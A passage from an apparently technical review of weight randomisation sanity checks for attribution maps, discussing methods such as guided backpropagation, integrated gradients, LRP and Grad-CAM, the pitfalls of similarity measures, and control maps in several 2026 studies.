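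Nie and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on a photograph of a tabby cat, using networks with random weights. It produced a recognisable cat from a convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise from a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. They then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected network, but even with 70,000 hidden units, the result didn't match the picture from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

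In this comparison, the picture appeared only with guided backpropagation. The plain gradient of the same random convolutional network was noise, so the comparison doesn't show that the architecture alone can preserve an image in the map. According to the proof, small patches help guided backpropagation because each patch needs far fewer filters than a whole photograph. The architecture therefore seems to contribute to the copying in guided backpropagation, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to preserve the image in every method's maps.

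### Feature salience in trained networks

If a map depends mostly on the image, it should also look similar for networks that have learned different things. Clark and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with the watermarked cats and dogs. They used the two training sets in which the watermark either predicted the class or was equally common in both classes, and a third with no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks for each condition, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

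They then made two versions of each test image, with and without the watermark, and measured the relative importance of the watermarked area:

RIW = average absolute score in the area / average absolute score in the image

An RIW of 1 means that the area gets no more credit per pixel than the rest of the image. RIW was typically near 1 without the watermark. It was near 2 when the watermark was present, even in networks trained without watermarked images.

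Two controls did not use the networks. One was a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, and the other was the raw image treated as its own attribution map. The table shows the percentage of the variance in RIW that each factor explained on its own. The last column shows how the watermark affected RIW when Clark and colleagues inverted the color coding, so that brighter pixels had lower values.

| Method | Watermark in test image | Training condition (all three) | Predictive or evenly spread watermark in training | Watermark's effect on RIW, inverted coding |
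|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% | Higher |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% | Lower or no clear change |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% | Lower |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 8% | 3% | Lower |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 15% | 3% | Higher |
| Laplace filter | 39% | 0% | 0% | Higher |
| Raw image | 51% | 0% | 0% | Lower |

The last column helps to separate the causes. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP multiply by the input when the baseline is zero, and LRP-ε is close to gradient times input. All three broadly followed the raw image, as we would expect if pixel values drove the scores. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ followed the edge detector's output instead. Both use modified backward rules, and Sixt and colleagues found convergence in common versions of LRP-αβ.

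Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the overall lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Of the five methods, all but deconvolution gave the lightness values more importance in brighter images, regardless of training condition.

They conclude that the salience of structures in the test image drives attribution more than what the network learned. The controls support this, but the percentages depend on the strength of the watermark, which was up to 80% opaque. A fainter one would probably have explained less of the variance. Some of the attribution to the watermark may also be correct. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the watermark affected their outputs, and a faithful map should show that.

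The networks trained with a predictive watermark had learned to rely on it, so the small difference between them and the networks trained with a watermark spread evenly across classes is harder to excuse.

The study used only trained networks, so it provides only indirect evidence about weight randomisation. The researchers used one standard type of convolutional network and each attribution method's default settings. They also didn't control the other informative parts of the photographs, so they can't rule out that the animals sometimes received even more credit than the watermark.

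### Competition between classes

Gupta and Arora proposed a fix for gradient times input that compares the maps for all classes at each pixel. A pixel keeps its score for the class being explained if that score is positive and the highest of any class, or negative and the lowest. Otherwise, the score becomes zero.

This makes the map of a random network nearly blank. Gupta and Arora estimate that if the scores for k classes are random, a pixel becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/k. But a pixel survives if the chosen class has either the highest or the lowest score there, so the share that survives is closer to 2/k, or 0.2% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

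In a trained network, the predicted class has a clearly higher output than the others, often two or four times as high. Its pixel scores add up to roughly that output, so it tends to win more pixels when the classes compete for them. Gupta and Arora used simulations to argue that a substantial part of the total score survives this competition.

The repair worked as intended in their example images. With competition, the VGG-19 map of a bird became almost blank when they randomised only the final layer, while ordinary gradient times input still showed the bird after they randomised several blocks. On VGG-16, competition removed much of the bird's outline from the LRP map, but not all of it. They give no similarity scores for these comparisons, so the evidence is mainly visual.

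Competition may or may not improve the explanation, depending on what the map is meant to explain. Suppose class A has the output 4x₁ + 6x₂ and class B has the output 5x₁. At (1, 1), the outputs are 10 and 5, and the map for A is (4, 6). Class B has the larger attribution at the first pixel, so competition changes A's map to (0, 6). The new map is a worse account of A's output of 10, because blanking x₁ would lower that output by 4. It is more useful for explaining why the model scored A above B, since x₁ contributes more to B than to A.

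But it doesn't answer that question accurately either. The difference between the outputs is −x₁ + 6x₂, so the correct map for it is (−1, 6). If B's output were 5x₁ + 5.9x₂, the second pixel's weight would be only 0.1 higher in A than in B, yet competition would still give that pixel 6. Subtracting B's map from A's would answer the question directly.

Competition helps even less when an LRP method has fully converged. Suppose every class gets the same pattern, with 62% of its output assigned to the first pixel and 38% to the second. If the outputs for A and B are 10 and 5, their maps are (6.2, 3.8) and (3.1, 1.9). A wins both pixels, so competition leaves its map unchanged. Now suppose randomising the final layer changes the outputs to 2 and 7. The maps become (1.24, 0.76) and (4.34, 2.66), so A loses both pixels and its map is blank. A tester would record a pass, although the trained network's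 map is the same one that failed without competition, and its pattern still doesn't explain why the network chose A.

Sixt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other repairs. One uses the basic LRP rule for the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps change under randomisation, but the later layers could only strengthen or weaken broad areas of the map, not bring out different details. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen one. This makes the result depend more on the class but does not remove the underlying convergence.

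## What can distort a weight randomisation test

The result of a weight randomisation test also depends on how the tester scales and compares the maps, which network and images they use, and which layers they randomise first. Any of these choices can make an attribution method look better or worse than it is.

### Signs, shared zeros and brightness

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published an early version of the test in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They reported that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation of absolute scores.

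Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which is named after the paper it answers. They argued that the evidence against integrated gradients on MNIST digits came from two decisions in the analysis, which were to drop the signs of the attributions and to count the black pixels. When the baseline is black, those pixels score zero for any network. They did not claim that attribution methods are trustworthy.

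Suppose a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated. The Spearman correlation then averages about

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

If two attribution maps are zero at the same pixels and have unrelated positive values elsewhere, their expected rank correlation depends on the share of zeros. It is 0 when there are no shared zeros, 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, and 0.98 at 80%, which is roughly the share of black pixels in an MNIST digit. A correlation close to 1 was therefore unavoidable, whatever the weights.

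Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digits, leaving out the black pixels. The absolute correlation fell sharply when they randomised the output layer, then stayed at about 0.4 because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. When they multiplied a digit by each of two unrelated random vectors, the two products had an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

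They raised a similar complaint about the pictures. When they drew positive and negative scores in separate color channels, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly changed sign as the layers became random. Even these pictures hide the size of the scores, because the software stretches every map to fill the color range. The pictures stayed just as vivid as the sum of the scores approached zero during the randomisation.

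In the later and better-known paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported signed and absolute correlations side by side, which largely settles the numerical dispute in favor of integrated gradients. They kept their objection to the pictures, arguing that a property such as the sum of the scores would not affect how people perceive a map. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that the question needed more work. The dispute does not change the result for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed after randomisation, with or without signs.

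In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third stage of the cascade, and their SSIM was about half that of the full version. They recommend that users compare both versions of a map.

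They also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying the sentiment of sentences. The median cosine similarity was near zero for both versions. BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores along this list, so positive and negative scores cancelled. They conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. That conclusion depends on the similarity measure, because Spearman correlation was close to zero for images too.

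Their results also suggest that some of the change in a map can be numerical error, which is not evidence that the method works. Random weights made the Inception network less smooth, so a sum over a fixed number of points approximated the integral less accurately. Infidelity, which measures the mismatch between the scores and the change in output, rose from 2.8 to over 12 million partway through the cascade. Larger outputs may explain part of that increase, since the measure depends on their scale.

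### Tasks with only one object

When an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a trained network relies on the digit and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so correct maps for both networks could highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld argue that similar maps may then reflect the task rather than a fault in the method. They suspect the same is true of ImageNet photographs with a single, centered object.

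They express the argument as a causal graph. The task T affects both the trained model and the image x, and the image and the model together determine the map S. They therefore call the task a confounder and propose averaging over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) × P(T = t | X = x)

Here M_t is the network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network of the same design. The 2018 test measures the difference S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) for only one task.

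Yona and Greenfeld then invented tasks in which a trained network should attend to something other than the whole picture:

- They erased the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the erasure.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- They placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of classes that included espresso and banana, and one from a group that included baboon and payphone. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy.

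Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all three tasks. In the example with an espresso and a baboon, the fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both photographs. The map from a pretrained ResNet-18 that had not learned the new task also highlighted both.

The researchers designed the tasks so that the early layers of the trained and random networks would respond differently. A network that learns to ignore the baboon probably sends little positive signal back to it, so guided backpropagation copies less of it. The random network has not learned to treat the two photographs differently. This fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation depends on the first convolutional layer.

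"Confounder" may be too strong a word, though. The tester keeps the image fixed and replaces the weights directly, so the task can't create a false link between the weights and the map. The experiments show that the effect of training on the map varies between tasks, which is a weaker but still important claim.

The revised test is also easy to pass. A method whose maps did not depend on the model for any ordinary task would still have a nonzero Λ if its maps differed on one invented task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the condition may be too weak to separate the many available methods. Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, and they compare trained networks only with fully random or differently trained ones. Guided backpropagation could pass all these comparisons solely because the lower layers differ, so they do not overturn Sixt and colleagues' finding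 that it fails when only the last layer is random.

### What the lower layers preserve

In cascading randomisation, the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, argue that a faithful map should then keep some of its structure. They write the network as

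f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the trained lower part and g the random upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A correct map gives that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomisation.

To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times and computed LRP maps. Hats, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed faint.

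Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, none negative, and every large one is at least K times as big as every small one. The tester draws the unit's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones make an even larger one is at most

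½ − (1/π) × arctan(K × √(n_L / n_S))

With K = 10, this is 3.2% when the groups are of equal size and 9.3% when there are nine times as many small activations as large ones. The parts of an image that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, regardless of the random weights in later layers.

The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on example maps to extend it to whole networks. The theorem also concerns the size of contributions, and random weights can still reverse their signs. The argument therefore explains a high correlation between absolute scores much better than one between signed scores.

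Networks with skip connections preserve even more. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the block's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps barely changed. Almost all of that change was in the part of the map that passed through the random weights. A complete change in the map would have been wrong, because the network's outputs had only partly changed.

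But this ResNet example covers only one random convolution. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, as soon as they randomised the first layer in the cascade. Preserved features can justify some similarity here, but an unchanged map can't explain why the network now gives different answers. By the end of the cascade every layer is random, so no trained features are left to preserve.

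### Randomising from the bottom up

Binder and colleagues suggest that starting the randomisation at the input might work better, since this destroys the strong activations first. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists starting at the input and starting at the output as versions of the same test, along with randomising single layers or the whole network. The two orders can produce quite different results.

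Hedström and colleagues compared randomising layers from the top down and from the bottom up on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. SSIM fell faster with the bottom-up order, and all the attribution methods did better. Guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions, had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation but changed clearly with the bottom-up order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

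Starting at the bottom also has a drawback, because the tester may not find out that a method ignores the later layers. If the method depends only on the early layers, its map changes at the first step and may stay different for the rest of the test. Guided backpropagation's better result is therefore compatible with its failure to explain the choice of class.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests an attribution method that explains how far apart a model places two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly. After the researchers shuffled the weights of nine layers, the rank correlation was −0.11 when they worked from the top down and 0.02 from the bottom up. When they shuffled one layer at a time, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. Shuffling only the layer that gave 0.92 would have made the method look much less sensitive to the model's weights.

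### How noise lowers similarity

The other main objection from Binder and colleagues concerns the similarity scores. They prove that, with the means and variances of two maps fixed and their covariance not negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Two unrelated noise maps have zero covariance, so a method that returns pure noise gets an almost perfect result. The same reasoning applies to Spearman correlation and mean squared error.

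Suppose the correct scores in two four-pixel attribution maps are (9, 7, 4, 2) for a trained model and (9, 7, 2, 4) for a partly randomised one. A second method adds 3 to two of the scores in each map and subtracts 3 from the other two.

| Method | Map of trained model | Map of randomised model | Spearman correlation | Error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (9, 7, 4, 2) | (9, 7, 2, 4) | 0.8 | 0 |
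| Noisy | (6, 10, 1, 5) | (12, 4, 5, 1) | 0 | 3 |

The noisy method does much better on the weight randomisation test, although all its scores are wrong. For the trained model, it ranks the wrong pixel as the most important. The errors cancel within each map, so checking the sum of the scores would not reveal them.

More generally, suppose the correct maps have correlation r and each map contains independent noise. If the correct scores have variance s² and the noise has variance n², the correlation between the noisy maps is about

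r × s² / (s² + n²)

If the noise varies as much as the scores, it halves the correlation. A tester who gets 0.4 can't tell whether the correct maps have a correlation of 0.4 or a correlation of 0.8 that noise has halved.

This matters for real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues argue that this effect helps the gradient and gradient times input pass the test, and helps integrated gradients to a lesser degree. As a further check, they scaled the maps to a mean square of 1 and measured the squared difference between them. Unrelated maps with a mean of zero have an expected squared difference of 2, and the gradient-based methods came close to that value.

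A gradient isn't random, since it is the same every time for a given model and input, and its rapid variation may be a real property of the function. But repeatability alone doesn't show that a map explains the model. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would return the same map every time for one model and an unrelated map for another, without explaining either.

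The choice of scaling can add further variation. The 2018 test scaled each map by its largest absolute score, which depends on one pixel. If that score rises from 10 to 100 and the others stay the same, the others become ten times smaller after scaling. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the mean squared score, which uses every pixel. Scaling doesn't affect rank correlation, but it can affect SSIM.

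### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the randomisation test because it ranked attribution methods differently from a test of trained models. They ran the second test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In each photograph, they took the 30 regions with the highest average attribution scores, replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy, and measured how far the class probability fell.

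Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better at finding influential regions than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues attribute the disagreement to noise and to the features that survive randomisation.

Another explanation is that the two tests measure different things. Blurring a dog will probably lower the score for "dog", so a method that highlights the dog does well in the occlusion test, even if it would also highlight the dog when explaining the score for "cat". The comparison also had no control map, such as an edge detector's output, so it doesn't show how much of guided backpropagation's lead came from the network. Binder and colleagues say that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, since it creates implausible images and the result depends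 on what replaces the occluded region.

A developer who uses attribution maps to debug a network needs them to change when the weights change, and randomising the weights checks this in an extreme case. Some critics argue that it is unclear what practical property the test measures, because nobody would deploy a randomised network. This seems too harsh, although a good result with random weights is little evidence of how the maps respond to smaller changes.

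### Averaging maps of noisy inputs

Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs. Their Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test tries to remove the noise before comparing the maps. The tester makes N copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, computes their maps and averages them. If eᵢ is the trained model's map for copy i, and êᵢ is the randomised model's map for the same copy, the result is

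q_smooth = ρ((1/N) Σ eᵢ, (1/N) Σ êᵢ)

where ρ is a similarity score, in this case SSIM. A low result is good, as in the original test. In the four-pixel example, a second noisy copy might give the trained model's map the opposite errors, (12, 4, 7, −1). The average with (6, 10, 1, 5) is then (9, 7, 4, 2), the correct map.

On ImageNet, increasing the number of copies, N, from 1 to 50 raised similarity strongly for gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad but barely changed it for guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, as expected from the noise argument. Results were fairly stable beyond 50 copies, so Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50.

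However, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either this kind of averaging leaves a lot of noise behind, or noise explains only a small part of the difference between the methods.

The smooth test also evaluates an averaged map that the user may never see. A good result for the average is little help to someone who uses the plain gradient, because they get the noisy map. Averaging also makes the plain gradient much the same as SmoothGrad, so the test cannot compare the two properly. The test needs at least 50 maps where the original needs one, the tester has to choose the amount of noise, and the result still relies on SSIM.

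### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The other repair, the Efficient Model Parameter Randomisation Test, does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. The tester randomises the whole network and measures how much the complexity of the map rises:

q_efficient = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after full randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores:

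ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ)

The tester sorts the scores into B bins, and pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. They expect a random network to produce a less informative map, with scores spread over more bins, so a positive result is good.

For example, the map (0, 0, 0, 8) has three scores in one bin and one in another, which gives an entropy of 0.56 with natural logarithms. If the map after randomisation is (1, 6, 3, 8), each score has its own bin and the entropy is 1.39. The relative increase in entropy is (1.39 − 0.56) / 0.56 ≈ 1.5.

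A map of pure noise no longer gets an almost perfect score, because its histogram looks much the same before and after randomisation and q is close to zero. In the experiments, random maps consistently scored lower than under the original test, though in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did slightly worse than random maps.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best on all four, and the rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing their 2018 order.

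Part of that reversal may come from the formula. With 100 bins, entropy can't exceed log(100) ≈ 4.6, so a noisy map that starts at 4.0 can score at most 0.15, while a cleaner one that starts at 2.0 can score up to 1.3. This test may therefore replace the original's bias toward noisy maps with a bias toward maps that look simple.

The histogram also does not record where the scores are. If randomisation turns (0, 0, 0, 8) into (8, 0, 0, 0), all the credit moves to a different pixel, but q is 0. A correct map can also become simpler after randomisation, as with the constant maps from LIME and KernelSHAP for the randomised ResNet-50 in *Playing the Network Backward*. A constant map has an entropy of 0, so q would be −1, the worst possible result.

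To compare the three tests, Hedström and colleagues changed inputs and weights either slightly or severely. A reliable test should give stable results after slight changes and different results after severe ones. They combined several such criteria into a score from 0 to 1 for each of 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of attribution methods. Each repaired version beat the original in 12 combinations, and at least one of them beat it in all 16. The better version's lead ranged from 0.001 to 0.14, and no test scored above 0.74. The repairs therefore made the test modestly more consistent, but that doesn't mean it measures the right thing.

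### Large failures and small differences

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They object to using the similarity score to judge anything more than whether randomisation had an effect.

When the outputs have changed, a near-perfect similarity is still hard to dismiss as a distortion of the test. Noise lowers similarity, so it can hide a failure but not create one. Shared zeros and single-object images can create false failures, so the high absolute correlations for integrated gradients on MNIST are weak evidence. The SplitLRP result in *Hidden Monotonicity* is much stronger evidence against the method. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so they can't explain the similarity. Surviving activations might explain a moderate rank correlation, but not one of about 1.00 while the network's class scores become random.

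The case against guided backpropagation is narrower than it was in 2018. Hedström and colleagues list it among the methods that pass the yes-or-no test, but it is still unsuitable for explaining why a network chose one class over another.

Small differences between methods are much weaker evidence. *qZACH-ViT* calls integrated gradients the most sensitive of six methods by all four of its measures, but its figures support this for only two. Grad-CAM (0.028) and RISE (−0.076) both had rank correlations closer to zero than integrated gradients (0.086), which indicates greater sensitivity. The comparison used 28 images, and even with many more, a gap between 0.028 and 0.086 would not show which map is more faithful.

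## Controls, thresholds and reporting in practice

A weight randomisation test produces a score, such as a correlation of 0.38 between the attribution maps from before and after randomisation. A single pass threshold for every method would make little sense, because unrelated maps can get quite different scores depending on how smooth or empty they are. The studies below, all from 2026, differ mainly in what they compare the score with.

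### Passes without a reference

Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, used Grad-CAM to explain three networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They randomised convolutional layers from the top down and compared the heatmaps by SSIM. They took "a clear reduction in SSIM" as confirmation that the heatmaps depend on what the networks had learned.

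This criterion sets no minimum size for the reduction. A method that mostly copies the input could meet it with a drop in SSIM from 1 to 0.9. Grad-CAM has passed stricter versions of the test, so the conclusion may well be right, but a fall in SSIM alone is weak evidence for it.

The choice of which layers to randomise is a bigger problem. For one of the networks, VGG-19, the researchers kept all the convolutional layers at the weights learned from ImageNet photographs and trained only new layers on top. Randomising the convolutional layers therefore left unchanged every weight VGG-19 had learned from X-rays. The result can show that the heatmaps depend on general image features, but not that they depend on anything the network learned about pneumonia. The test also covered only the three separate networks and not the most accurate system, a support vector machine classifier that used selected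 features from two of them.

In *AgroXAI*, Sathish Kumar and Balaji (2026) give more detail about their test of a transformer that recognises plant species and disease from leaf photographs. They computed Grad-CAM++ maps for 30 images, then reset one part of the model at a time, restoring the trained weights before each reset.

| Part reset | Pearson correlation with original map | Overlap of the high-scoring regions |
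|---|---|---|
| Classification head | 0.107 | 0.224 |
| Final stage | 0.379 | 0.297 |
| Final two stages | 0.132 | 0.196 |

Overlap here is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Sathish Kumar and Balaji conclude that the maps depend on learned weights. They also warn against reading the rows as a steady decline, because the three resets were separate experiments.

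The correlation of 0.379 is hard to interpret without a reference. If the maps of two different leaves typically correlate at 0.4, because most leaves fill the middle of the photograph, then resetting the final stage removed nearly everything specific to the image. If different leaves correlate at 0.05, a good part of the original map remained. The overlaps need a reference too. Elsewhere in the study, "high-scoring" means the top quarter of the map. If that definition applies here, two unrelated regions would share 1/16 of the image and together cover 7/16, giving an overlap of 0.14, so all three values are above chance.

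The researchers could have made a better comparison using the five copies of the model they had already trained from different starting points. The correlation between those copies' maps would have shown how similar maps from equally good models are.

In another experiment in the same study, blanking the top-scoring 20% of the leaf, according to a combination of three attribution methods, lowered the model's confidence by 0.251 on average. Blanking random areas of the same size lowered it by 0.226, and the difference was not statistically significant. Blanking the lowest-scoring 20% lowered it by only 0.077, so without the random control, the result for the top-scoring areas would have looked convincing.

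### A floor and a ceiling

Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, measured both ends of the scale. They used six pretrained image networks, three convolutional and three transformers. They left each network's weights unchanged and trained a single linear layer, the head, on top to classify cattle in photographs as healthy or as having foot-and-mouth or lumpy skin disease. They trained 25 heads per network, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points.

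The ceiling is the correlation between two maps made by splitting the 25 heads into two groups and mapping each group separately. It shows how similar the maps are when nothing important has changed. The floor is the correlation between a map and the map of a different image from the same class. It captures the similarity that comes from the method's general style and from the way people photograph cattle.

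The ceiling was between 0.950 and 0.983. Randomising the head reduced the correlation with the original map to between 0.025 and 0.191, averaged over 24 images. In two of the six networks the correlation fell below the floor, meaning that the original map resembled the map of another animal more than it resembled the new map of the same photograph. This is much stronger evidence than a drop of unstated size. The test also targets the right weights, since only the head was trained on the cattle photographs.

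They then randomised the pretrained networks block by block, on 12 images. When only the last block was randomised, the correlations were between −0.070 and 0.105. By the end of the cascade, one network returned an empty map for 8 of the 12 images, so they reported its result as undefined. This is more informative than setting the similarity to zero, which would make the result look like an excellent pass.

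These results are for Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks and for a related product of gradients and activations on the transformers. Valerio and Ticona also tried LeGrad, which builds a map from a transformer's attention layers. It behaved very differently when only the last block was random:

| Transformer | LeGrad correlation, last block random | Images whose predicted class changed | LeGrad correlation, full cascade |
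|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 AugReg | 0.958 | 8 of 12 | 0.003 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.938 | 4 of 12 | −0.060 |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | 0.957 | 6 of 12 | 0.122 |

The middle column matters as much as the correlations because it shows that the model changed its prediction for a third to two thirds of the images, while the maps barely changed. A stable map might have been correct if the predictions had stayed the same. Valerio and Ticona conclude that such a map does not reflect the decision it accompanies, and they left LeGrad out of their main figure.

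A likely reason is that LeGrad combines contributions from many layers. Suppose a map is the sum of 12 equally large, unrelated contributions, one per block, and the tester replaces one of them with noise. The old and new maps still share 11 of the 12 contributions, so their correlation is 11/12 ≈ 0.92. If the contributions resemble each other, the correlation will be higher. This would explain the high values after one block and the collapse after all of them. A tester who had run only the full cascade and reported its endpoint would therefore have given LeGrad a clear pass.

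The study tested only 12 images, so its 4 changed predictions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 61%. The ceiling comes from heads that share one pretrained network, and it would probably be lower if it included the variation from retraining the whole network. The LeGrad result would also be easier to judge next to LeGrad's own floor, because a method whose maps of different cows already correlate at 0.9 would score highly whatever happened to the weights.

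### Comparing random networks with each other

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, tested attribution maps for a weather model. The model takes two past states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. Each map explains one predicted number, such as the temperature at one place, by scoring about 4.8 million input values. These values belong to 166 fields, each covering one variable at one time across the whole globe.

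The researchers replaced all the weights at once and repeated this with five random seeds. They then made four comparisons:

- The trained model's map with each random model's map.
- The random models' maps with each other.
- The trained model's map with the input itself.
- The random models' maps with the input.

The similarity between maps from random models shows how much of a map comes from the input, the network's architecture and the attribution method. If the trained model's map is as similar to the random models' maps as those maps are to each other, training has had no visible effect on it. With five random seeds, there are five trained–random pairs and ten random–random pairs.

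For each pair of models they calculated two scores. One was the Pearson correlation between the full maps. They avoided Spearman correlation because each prediction depends mostly on nearby places, so the maps are close to zero almost everywhere, and these shared near-zeros would have raised the score for no good reason. The other was Kendall's τ between the rankings of the 166 fields. It takes every pair of fields, 13,695 in all, and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

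τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For two predictions during Hurricane Laura in 2020, one of temperature and one of precipitation, the trained model's integrated gradients attributions were less similar to the random models' attributions than those were to each other. This held for both the maps and the rankings. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen predictions and 50 with especially large errors, and gradient times input did about as well. Lucatelli and colleagues note that integrated gradients did worse in earlier work on images.

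This design partly addresses the objection that noise passes the randomisation test. A method that returned new noise every time would have a similarity near 0 in both model comparisons, so there would be no gap between them. A method that copied the input would have a similarity of 1 in all four comparisons.

A good method can also show no gap. In an image classifier, the plain gradients of two random networks may be unrelated, so their similarity is already about 0 and the trained model's map has no room to score lower. The comparison works best when random models have something in common, as they do in this weather model, where a direct connection passes the latest value at the target location to the output whatever the weights are. The Pearson correlation may depend heavily on that one location, since a few very large scores can dominate it.

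Only the comparisons with the input could show that larger fields tended to get more credit. The maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the input fields, but the ranking of the fields by attribution resembled their ranking by size. Integrated gradients could therefore have been largely measuring the size of the input. To test this, the researchers set each field in turn to its training average and recorded how far the prediction moved. The movements followed the attribution scores more closely than they followed the fields' sizes, which supports the scores.

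This study did not compare two trained models, so we don't know how much of the difference between the trained and random maps would also appear between two good forecasting models.

### Control maps that ignore the model

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution method for VideoMamba, a video classifier that reads a clip patch by patch and carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next. The method, also called READ, divides the memory that the classifier uses for its answer into contributions from individual patches, and needs only one forward run of the model. The paper also includes two control maps that don't use the model. The Centre control always highlights the middle of the frame, and the Random control gives each patch a random score.

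The table shows results for short clips of people handling objects. The weight check compares maps before and after the researchers randomised all the weights. The class checks compare the map for the predicted class with the map for another class, either the runner-up or one chosen at random. "Hits the object" is the share of frames in which the highest score falls inside a box annotators drew around a hand or object. For the last column, the researchers restored patches to a blanked clip, highest-scoring first, and averaged the model's confidence over the process. They then subtracted its average confidence as patches were removed from the original clip in the same order, so higher is better.

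| Method | All weights random | Runner-up class | Random class | Hits the object | Restoring minus removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | −0.031 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.32 | – | 0.70 | 0.217 |
| MambaLRP | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.09 | 0.90 | 0.474 |
| READ | 0.06 | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.390 |

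The controls score 1.00 in the first three columns because neither the weights nor the class can affect them. This is a failing score, and all four real methods are far from it. But the Random control scores 1.00 only because it uses the same random numbers for both models. If the researchers had drawn new numbers after the randomisation, it would have scored about 0 and tied with the best method. Including both versions in a study shows readers what a failing score looks like and how easily random noise can pass the test.

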